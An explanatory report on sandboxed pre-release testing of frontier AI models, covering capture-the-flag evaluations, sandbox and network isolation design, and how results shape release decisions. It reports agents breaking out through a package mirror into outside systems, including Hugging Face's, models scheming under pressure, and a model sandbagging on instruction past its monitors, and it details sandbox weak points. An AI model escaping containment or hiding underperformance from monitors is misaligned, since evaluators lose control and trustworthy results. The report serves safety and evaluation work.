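# Sandboxed Testing of Powerful AI Models Before Release, and the Pressure to Cut It Short

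## What is a sandboxed test of an AI model, and who runs it?

Companies that build powerful AI models run many of their pre-release tests inside closed computer environments. In one common test, the testers tell an unreleased model that it is an employee of a certain company and that a file on another machine in the company's network contains a secret. The model has to break in and retrieve the secret, using any method it chooses. The company is fictional, the network is simulated, and a program logs what the model does. The model passes if it returns the right secret.

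Security professionals call this exercise "capture the flag", where the flag is the secret. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes tests in this format. Each attempt is a "run", which Fortune (2026) explains as a single session in which a model gets a task in a controlled environment and leaves a log for reviewers. Runs are cheap enough to repeat many times. When Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, it had 141,006 runs to examine, counting only those in which Claude might have reached the internet.

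In this field, a model is the trained program that takes in text or images and produces a response. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes models as the engine of an AI system, and the system as the whole product, including its user interface and content filters. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to work through many steps on its own. The hidden-file test needs an agent, because a model without tools could describe how to search a network but could not search it. This report is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

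"Sandbox" has several easily confused meanings. In computer security, a sandbox restricts what an untrusted program can do and access. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) points out that AI researchers also use the word for simulators, virtual copies of physical machines and supervised trials. Lawyers use "regulatory sandbox" for a scheme in which an authority lets firms try something out under supervision. For agents, the narrow security sense is the useful one. The sandbox is a computer environment closed off from other systems, so the agent's actions have no effect outside it unless the isolation fails.

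Singh and colleagues describe a sandbox as a list of eight parts, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R), which fits the hidden-file test quite well. U is the system under test, here the agent. E is its environment, the made-up company's machines. B is the boundary that keeps the agent's traffic in. C covers whatever the testers can vary, such as the wording of the task. M is the monitoring, and I is the means of stepping in, since somebody must be able to stop the run. A is the record that remains afterwards, most importantly the transcript of what the agent wrote and did. R is the risk that remains despite these measures. A sandbox therefore has to both contain and observe the agent, and it can do one well and the other badly. People sometimes confuse a sandbox with a benchmark, which is only a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule and may run inside or outside a sandbox.

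Some sandboxes allow internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, used to leave it on in its cyber tests because a human attacker would have it and the agent needed to download tools. The sandbox in those tests separated the agent from AISI's own systems, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. AISI has since decided that testers must justify internet access case by case.

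Deploying a model means making it available for use, whether to the public, to a few trusted partners, or to the developer's own staff. Internal deployment often comes first. A test run before the public release is called a pre-deployment evaluation. At release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards.

### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Tests of these models measure three different things. A capability test measures what a model can do. A behaviour test measures what it tends to do when it can choose. A safeguard test measures whether the protections around it hold against attempts to get past them.

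AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good example of a capability test. The institute had built a simulated attack on a corporate network, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover and which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed all 32. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

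AISI had told the model to attack and had given it network access, so the result has no bearing on whether the model would attack anyone unasked. The simulated company also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether it could break into a well-defended system. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial controls.

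Many capability tests need no sandbox. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also lists automatically marked question sets, long sessions in which experts probe a model by hand, and studies that compare people using a model with people using ordinary tools such as internet search. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry association, describes three usual ways for a developer to judge whether a model is dangerous. The developer may compare the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe enough. It may test for one particular skill, such as a laboratory technique whose difficulty keeps novices from making a biological weapon. Or it may simulate a long stretch of the feared attack, with and without the model's help, and count the successes. In each case it checks the result against a capability threshold,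 a level of dangerous ability set in advance at which the developer says it will add protections or hold the model back.

Behaviour is harder to measure than capability. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, concentrates on "scheming", meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Its *Scheming research* includes an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints, which are saved versions from earlier in development. Behaviour and capability are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. In a December 2024 study, Apollo found that several of six frontier models could scheme when testers pushed them strongly towards a goal. This shows what the models can do under pressure, but it is harder to find out how often they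 would scheme in ordinary use. A single capture-the-flag run can also provide evidence of both capability and behaviour, because the result shows whether the agent could reach its goal and the transcript records how it went about it.

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what a released model will do. Testers leave them switched on and attack them, for instance by looking for phrasings that get the model to give help it should refuse. If an attack works, the developer can fix the weakness before the public finds it. A safeguard test is hard to interpret without a capability test, because weak filters matter little if the model has no dangerous capabilities. If it does have them, the argument for releasing it may depend entirely on the filters. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers' safety policies therefore require a second assessment of overall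 risk once the safeguards are in place.

### Why the safeguards come off

If the model in the hidden-file test refuses to break in on the grounds that hacking is wrong, the testers don't learn whether it could have done so, which is all a capability test is meant to find out. They also can't rely on the refusal, because outsiders keep finding new ways around safeguards after release. A developer that had tested the model only with its safeguards in place would then learn what it can do without them at the same time as everyone else.

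Testers therefore often run capability tests with some or all safeguards off. The outer layer of safeguards consists of usage monitoring and classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests or answers), which are separate from the model and easy to remove. The inner layer is the model's own safety training, and to remove that the developer has to make a separate version of the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, even a harmful one. In several of its 2026 cyber tests, Anthropic removed only the outer layer. AISI asks for the helpful-only version as well as the one meant for release, a way to turn the safeguards on and off, and the means to give the model extra training, because otherwise it may underestimate what a determined user could get out of the model.

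Removing safeguards for a test adds risk. A released model is trained to refuse harmful requests and runs behind filters and monitoring. The agent in a cyber test has lost some of that protection and has instructions to attack, and the test is run because nobody yet knows how capable the agent is. The sandbox is most of what keeps it from reaching other people's computers. Anthropic acknowledges this risk and calls the practice safe only if the environment contains the model. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted on real systems outside the test environment. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its own models did.

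Leaving the safeguards on during testing only postpones the danger until the model has many more users and the developer knows less about it. Instead, the sandbox seems to need security that matches the model's abilities, and testers have to judge how much is enough before they have measured the model.

### Who does the testing

The developer does much of the testing itself, because it has the model first and has the computers and engineers to test it. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, when it ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and has added harder sets as the models improved. OpenAI ran experiments in-house to find out how dangerous its freely downloadable gpt-oss models could become if someone retrained them for harm. It asked outsiders to review the methods because, it said, few organisations beyond the large laboratories could have repeated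 the experiments. But a developer testing its own model may find only what it expects to find, and OpenAI gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason to bring in others.

Some third-party evaluators are private organizations. METR is a nonprofit best known for estimating how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable models that the participating companies were using internally, along with unpublished information on how the companies used and monitored them. Apollo Research tests models for scheming. Irregular builds cyber test environments for Anthropic and has assessed OpenAI's GPT-5. These groups usually see a model before the public does. OpenAI stated in a Future of Life Institute safety survey, *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), that its outside testers had received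 both early checkpoints and the final candidates of its o3 model.

Outside assessors work on the developer's terms, however. OpenAI requires them to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving it. It offers all of them payment, which some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result. Even if payment doesn't depend on the result, an assessor who wants access to the next model has a reason to avoid conflict with the developer over this one.

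That worry applies less to public bodies, at least financially. AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States test models for their governments. State testers can draw on secret intelligence about weapons and attackers that no private group has, and their findings help a government prepare even when the developer changes nothing. They still need the developer's cooperation to get good access. Their tests also don't certify that a model is safe. In its early account, AISI judged the science too young for any independent evaluator to do that.

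In November 2026 OpenAI tried a closer arrangement. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff will work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics think the company has delivered much less. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such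 work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic has its own programme, led by the consultancy Accenture, which is already its business partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that all of this is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see.

The company with the most to lose from a bad result has a large say in who tests its model, how deeply and for how long. A pre-release test protects the public only if a bad result can delay the release, or at least change what the developer releases. A delay means weeks or months without income from a model that has already cost a great deal to train, while competitors release theirs. AISI observed early on that independent testers often work under time pressure because deployment is imminent. California, which sued OpenAI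 in November 2026, alleges that the company has a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Whether or not the state can prove this, even a conscientious developer faces the same conflict whenever a model is otherwise ready to sell but a test that might find a problem has another month to run.

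## How is the test environment built, and what happens during a run?

In a test built with Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, the sandbox holds only the computer that the agent operates. The model itself runs outside the sandbox, usually on its developer's servers, and produces only text. To look at a file, it writes a request to run a command. A separate program, the runner, runs the command inside the sandbox and sends the output back to the model as the next message in the conversation. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the model gives an answer or runs out of time.

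UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives three reasons for separating the model from the sandbox. Commands enter the sandbox only through Inspect, so testers can control them in one place. Testers can change features and permissions to suit each evaluation. They can also adapt the environment as models become more capable and need a more secure sandbox. The separation also protects passwords and keys. METR runs its tests on Hawk, its own platform built on Inspect. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes the runner as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted. The runner holds the credentials for calling the model and has an open internet connection. The sandbox has no internet access by default and does not hold those credentials, so an agent that gained complete control of it would not find them there.

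The runner therefore needs the most protection, and it has to read whatever comes back from the sandbox. UK AISI expects that agents may one day attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox, and is considering how to prevent this.

Much outside testing depends on Inspect, the toolkit AISI published in May 2024. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted Inspect's sandboxing tools. A flaw in Inspect could therefore affect several evaluators at once, although many people read and correct its code.

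### One run from prompt to score

UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation includes a small capture-the-flag test that shows the whole sequence. The tester supplies a set of challenges with their correct flags, an agent with tools, and a scorer, the program that marks the answer. For larger cyber tests, UK AISI's *Evaluation Configuration* specifies two files, one describing the evaluation and the other the machines in the sandbox and how they connect.

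Before the model receives anything, Inspect starts a fresh sandbox for the challenge, copies in the files and runs any set-up script. In the small test, the sandbox is a single Linux machine. UK AISI's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a harder set from Google DeepMind, uses separate machines for the attacker and the victim.

The prompt then tells the model that it is a capture-the-flag player, describes what a flag looks like, and tells it to explore the system with its two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python code. The model may submit up to three answers, and the whole conversation is limited to 30 messages. Each command uses two messages, the request and the result, so a model that runs one command at a time can run roughly 14 commands.

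Suppose the flag is in a compressed archive. The model sends a command to list the files, and Inspect runs it and returns the list. The model then tries to open the archive, but the command fails because the model's account lacks permission. Inspect returns this error too, since a human player would also see it and try something else. If the connection to the sandbox itself breaks, Inspect does not return that error to the model and marks the run as an error, so that a broken machine isn't counted as a lack of skill. Eventually the model opens the archive, reads the flag and submits it.

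The scorer checks only whether the correct flag appears in the answer. An agent that solves the puzzle gets the same mark as one that finds a copy of the flag left in the wrong folder, so testers have to read the transcript to tell them apart. A model could also remember a flag from its training data. The published build files of the Google DeepMind set contain placeholders instead of the flags, so that programs collecting training text from the web don't pick up the answers.

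The result also depends on how repeated runs are combined. Google DeepMind gave its agent ten tries at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one try worked. Under this rule, an agent with a 10% chance on each independent try would pass about 65% of the time. The rule is reasonable for testing whether a patient attacker could get the result, but it shows little about how reliable the agent is. Under it, Claude Mythos Preview's 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts on AISI's simulated network would count simply as a success.

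Inspect logs the conversation, the commands and the score. It also keeps trace logs of when each command in the sandbox began and ended, which help testers find commands that got stuck. Inspect keeps these records outside the sandbox, so an agent that stays inside can't rewrite them. But the records can be incomplete, because a command may start a program that does far more than it prints, and the log has only the printed output. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* also warns that the built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output by default, and may drop the rest without an error.

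When the task ends, Inspect deletes the sandbox and its network but leaves anything that several runs share. Each run has its own sandbox, so one agent's changes shouldn't affect the next run. Testers who want to find out what went wrong can tell Inspect to keep the sandbox so they can examine it.

### Containers and virtual machines

The strength of a sandbox depends heavily on the kernel, the core of an operating system. Programs have to go through it to reach files, memory and the network. Code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it.

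A container, the lightest kind of sandbox, is a group of ordinary programs that use the host machine's kernel but have a restricted view of the machine. A full virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, also has its own kernel but leaves out most of the imitated hardware. Software called a hypervisor separates both kinds of virtual machine from the host. gVisor falls between containers and virtual machines. It is an ordinary program that imitates a kernel and answers most of the sandboxed programs' requests itself, so few reach the host's kernel.

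Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, ran the same trivial command 100 times in five products and counted how many kinds of request the isolating software made to the host's kernel. The count was 57 for the container product, 33 for gVisor, and between 5 and 22 for the three microVM products. Fewer kinds of request should leave an attacker fewer places to look for a flaw.

Their second measurement complicates this. They checked how many of 14 kernel features used in earlier attacks a program in each sandbox could still reach. It could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in the best microVM, 11 in the container, and 11 and 12 in the other two microVMs. Reaching a feature is far from breaking out through it, and in a microVM the feature may belong to the sandbox's own kernel. Even so, using a microVM doesn't guarantee that it is configured well. Andronchik and Lokhmakov declined to rank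 the sandboxes overall.

| Kind of sandbox | What it shares with the host | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel and the hardware | Least: it starts quickly, uses standard files and can use graphics processors |
| gVisor | The kernel, behind an imitation of one | No graphics processors on METR's platform |
| MicroVM | The hardware, divided by a hypervisor | No graphics processors on METR's platform; fixed memory and processor share; some older or unusual programs fail |
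| Full virtual machine | The hardware, divided by a hypervisor | A whole operating system to build, start and store; two of Inspect's options can't reuse standard container files |

METR's *Isolation Levels* gives figures for how much the stricter settings reduce speed. In one locked-down type of microVM, with half a processor, a loop that started one small program after another managed about 35 a second. In a more open configuration of the same type, it managed about 410. The locked-down version is slower because every program has to wait until the system has recorded its start. Virtualisation doesn't explain the gap, since both were microVMs. The delay would barely affect an agent that reads files and thinks for a while between commands, but it would noticeably slow one that compiles a large piece of software.

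Graphics processors are a bigger problem, because tests of AI research skill often need them. None of METR's hardened options can pass one through to the agent. A tester can still give the agent one, but that part of the sandbox then runs as an ordinary container on the host's kernel. METR advises compensating with measures such as cutting off internet access or having people approve the agent's actions.

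METR uses an ordinary container unless the tester or the platform's operator asks for something stricter. UK AISI recommends full virtual machines for high-risk evaluations and offers a plug-in for them. AISI's guidance separates three decisions: which tools the agent gets, how well the sandbox protects the host computer, and what the agent can reach over a network. A strong setting on one doesn't make up for a weak setting on another. For example, a full virtual machine with open internet access protects the host computer, but the agent can still reach other computers over the internet.

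### Network control

The safest network setting is no connection at all, and a simple capture-the-flag challenge works well without one. If a test has an attacker machine and a victim machine, the tester can connect them through an internal network that has no route outside.

UK AISI set the configuration that Inspect generates for Docker, the most common container software, to turn off the network by default. A custom configuration replaces the generated one completely, including the line that turns off the network. Unless the tester adds that line back, Docker uses its own default, which allows outgoing internet connections. This affects any cyber test with several machines, because those tests need a custom configuration. When METR's platform runs tests on its own cluster, it blocks the internet unless the configuration enables it, and it rejects some ambiguous configurations.

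Some tests need access to a few outside addresses, which the tester can put on an approved list. Inspect supports such lists when it runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, as UK AISI's *Cybench* describes. On METR's platform, a strict sandbox usually reaches approved addresses through a proxy, a server that checks each outgoing request. The proxy allows requests that read from a site and blocks most that write to it. For example, an agent can copy a project from GitHub but can't upload one.

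METR acknowledges that approved lists are tedious to maintain and can still let information out. It requires the exact name of every site, and a single download from Hugging Face, where people share AI models and data, involves additional addresses that the tester may not know about. Even a request to read a page contains some text, which the receiving site can store, and an approved site may do something unexpected when it gets the request.

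Some tools bypass the sandbox's network. Several AI companies offer web search that runs on their own servers, where the sandbox's rules have no effect. METR tells testers to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access, and to leave it off in high-risk tests unless the tool itself is being tested. Custom tools can cause the same problem in Inspect because their code runs outside the sandbox, alongside the runner, and only the commands they pass to the sandbox run inside it.

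A tester can also keep an internal copy of software that may be needed during a run, so that agents can install it without internet access. OpenAI used this approach for much of its research.

### OpenAI's environment before July 2026

OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container and controlled the network separately. The aim was to provide a usable computer, which could include a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. Depending on the task, some runs were meant to have no internet access or tools, and others had limited browsing or software installation.

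Testers give the agent access to software because many ordinary programming tasks can't begin without packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries. Testers could install everything in advance, but UK AISI points out that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need in a long task. If the right package is missing, the agent may fail for a reason unrelated to its ability.

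OpenAI therefore ran internal mirrors, servers that hold copies of public packages. One of them used Artifactory, a commercial product. Agents could install what they needed from a mirror instead of the public registries, which reduced direct contact with the outside and made the runs more reliable. For tasks that involved web pages, OpenAI could add a web cache, a service that supplied internet content under central rules.

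These controls were supposed to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic and visits to forbidden sites, and to show which model had done what on the network. OpenAI says the design balanced security and usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time.

In July 2026, agents reached the internet through the package mirror, a weak point in the design that is easier to see in hindsight. The mirror needed an outside connection to fetch new packages, and the agents needed a connection to the mirror. The barrier between the agents and the internet therefore included a large piece of ordinary software with undiscovered flaws. OpenAI could give every run a fresh container, but the mirror stayed in place between runs, and many runs used it with the same credentials.

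OpenAI is now replacing this arrangement. High-risk code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, behind two independent sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. It built the new design on the assumption that any single part may fail, which seems a much better starting point. High-risk runs can still use a cached internet service, but only when a specific task needs one.

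### A sandbox inside a sandbox

Some tests check whether an agent can break out of its sandbox. Testers usually put that sandbox inside a second one, because an agent that escaped a single sandbox would have access to the tester's machine.

UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test set in which the agent works in a deliberately breakable container inside a hardened virtual machine. An agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, so testers can watch a real escape succeed without exposing real infrastructure. The set has 18 scenarios covering the software that manages containers, the software that runs them, and the kernel underneath.

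The same design is useful when nobody wants the agent to escape. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a commercial version for coding agents. Each agent runs in a microVM with its own kernel, and Docker counts five layers of protection around the user's computer. Inspect also has a "local" setting that adds no isolation, which UK AISI's *Sandboxes* reserves for evaluations that already run inside another sandbox.

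Nesting works best when the two layers fail for different reasons. Nested containers generally share a host kernel, so a single kernel flaw could defeat both. If the container is inside a virtual machine, the agent has to find a second, different flaw. But nesting only protects the host. If both layers let traffic through to the same package server, an agent that can misuse the server doesn't need to break either layer. This is presumably why OpenAI's new design has two layers of network control as well as stronger sandboxes.

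### What realism costs

A fully closed sandbox with one machine and one puzzle is easy to secure, but it reveals little about what an agent could do in the world. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved on from public capture-the-flag challenges because they were unrealistic and fairly simple, and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders use. AISI began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems and defensive tools. UK AISI reports that its tests now extend to simulated company networks and critical national infrastructure.

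Testers can create much of this realism inside the sandbox. A simulated company with 50 computers needs no more internet access than one with a single computer. The larger simulation takes longer to build and has more settings to get wrong, but the main drawback is the extra money and staff time it requires.

Other realistic features require something from outside. UK AISI says that many of its evaluations need services that it doesn't control. An agent may have to read documentation, work with code repositories or use another company's tools, and some tests examine how it reacts to hostile content on the web. Each of these makes the result more informative and gives the agent another possible way out:

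- Live web pages show whether an agent can find and use current information, but the connection that brings them in can also carry requests out. A saved copy is safer, but the agent gets stuck as soon as it follows a link to a page that nobody saved.
- Real software lets testers measure whether an agent can find flaws in programs that people actually use. The agent may then need to install further packages, and the server that supplies them becomes part of the barrier.
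- Shared services are cheap to run and resemble what an agent would meet in a real company. They also connect runs that the testers think of as separate, and they remain after the sandboxes are gone.

Closing all of the sandbox's outside connections would make tests less informative, mostly by making agents look weaker than they are. An agent might fail only because it couldn't download a tool, and the developer might then release it with too little protection. Opening whatever connections the test needs was easier to defend when agents could do little with them, but the models for which a realistic test matters most are also the most likely to find a way out through those connections.

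UK AISI tries to match the containment to the risk of each evaluation. That seems sensible, though it relies on an estimate of the model's ability, which the test itself is supposed to provide. For high-risk runs, METR recommends human approval, where a person reviews the agent's actions as they happen and can end the run. This lets testers keep a realistic feature and watch how the agent uses it, but a person must monitor the whole run, which would be very hard to arrange at the scale of Anthropic's cyber tests.

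## How do test results affect release, and is release the right point to test?

A test run produces a score and a transcript, and the developer should work out much of what these would mean for release before running the test. The developer identifies how the model could cause serious harm, chooses tests for the abilities that such harm would require, and sets a capability threshold. A model that crosses the threshold needs extra protections, and the developer then judges how good they are and decides whether to release the model fully, release it with restrictions or withhold it.

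OpenAI followed these steps with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 after concluding that the model had reached "Critical", the top level on the company's scale of cyber danger.

### From a threat to a threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three cyber catastrophes that a malicious user might cause with the model's help: an attack program that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the skill, time, money or effort the attacker needs. It also considers whether the model might break into somebody's systems without a malicious user, on its own initiative, while doing an ordinary task.

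Nobody can test these catastrophes directly, so testers measure abilities that would contribute to them. AISI recommends matching the test to the imagined attacker, such as by using prompts a novice would write if the concern is novices. It also found that a model's skill can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of low skill in the others. Ideally, testers would decide in advance which scores count as crossing the threshold.

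OpenAI comes closest to that ideal in biology, where "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. One test has 322 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. Human experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78%. On a second test, about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% threshold, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI wanted an upper limit on the model's ability, so it counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90% and put Astra over the threshold. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

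The line for Critical in biology is more of a guess. OpenAI set several of these lines through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting them is difficult. In one test, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI put the line at 0.60 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, and Astra scored 0.40. Astra stayed below the line on each of the four current tests.

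Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cyber if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers don't know about, at every level of severity in many "hardened" (well-protected) critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. No test score translates directly into either condition, because people have to decide how many systems are "many" and how well protected a "hardened" system must be.

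### How OpenAI classified Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and its experts' opinions. It did not yet claim that the model met the definition. But a developer that waits for proof before adding protections uses the model without them in the meantime, so "cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger for at least the first precautions.

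OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks gathering more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in browsers such as Chrome. OpenAI suspected the score was too high because the model had learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second set of 20 flaws that became public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and found two zero-days in the process.

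The strongest evidence came from long attempts on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but did not suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are additional agents under its direction. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a web browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

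The outside evaluator Irregular found a large improvement, but its results were more limited. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved.

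On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. One could reasonably dispute this, because a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and Irregular and OpenAI may not mean the same thing by "hardened". Given the doubt, OpenAI chose the stricter level, which is probably how a threshold like this should work. But the same loose wording would let a developer under more pressure choose the lower level, and outsiders would find it hard to prove that choice wrong.

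### What the classification changed

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. So Astra's classification affected OpenAI's own research before it affected any customer. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model, limited their access to networks and tools, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security rules.

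Another reason for OpenAI to slow down was that in July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a cyber test that did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. It estimated that the new monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

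To release Astra, OpenAI needed protection against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. It tested the protection against malicious users with jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Four private companies also searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI added monitoring that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

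The release began on 3 September. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes giving access first to selected organisations, then within days to paying ChatGPT users and other companies' software. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Vetted defenders would get access to them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

These groups use the same model with different safeguards. When OpenAI asked Astra to write small programs proving that flaws could be exploited, the standard version completed 2.4% of the requests and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. For authorised practice attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber work. A restricted release therefore depends heavily on the safeguards, because the model still has the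 ability that led OpenAI to call it Critical, and an attacker who gets past the refusals and filters can use it.

The safeguards also affect ordinary customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned they might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but when a company has built the model into its own software, the task stops.

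OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, recommended releasing Astra, and the company's leadership made the final decision. They had to judge whether the safeguards had reduced the risk enough. If they had decided the risk was still too high, the Preparedness Framework would have required OpenAI to hold Astra back.

The thresholds in the system card cover biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement, so some bad results don't cross any of them. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose and hide it, the monitors usually missed it. OpenAI called the trend serious but released the model anyway, because other tests suggested that Astra was more likely to respect its limits. That may have been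 a fair judgement, but there was no rule set in advance for how bad the result had to be to stop the release.

### What a simulated attack shows

Results from outside testers also go into the same decision, and many come from simulations. AISI's "The Last Ones" tests whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network from beginning to end. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The test can't show whether a model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical, because the simulated network had no active defenders.

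Mythos Preview also succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. UK AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards became the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a second-hand news brief, reports that an update in May raised Mythos's result on "The Last Ones" to 6 of 10. It also reports that Mythos completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no frontier model had done before. If the brief is right, a developer that had relied on the April failure would have had to revise its conclusion about a month later.

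A success in a capability test proves that a model can do something under the test conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it too little time, too little computing power or the wrong tools. OpenAI therefore treats its own scores as a lower limit on what the model can do. A simulation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, for example by leaving out defenders. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, an announcement of AISI's first trends report, cautions that such results describe abilities in controlled tests, not current real-world risk.

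AISI's test of supply-chain attacks measures behaviour instead. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. Astra could not reach a real network, and other AI models simulated the responses to its actions, so it could attack imaginary outsiders without harming anyone.

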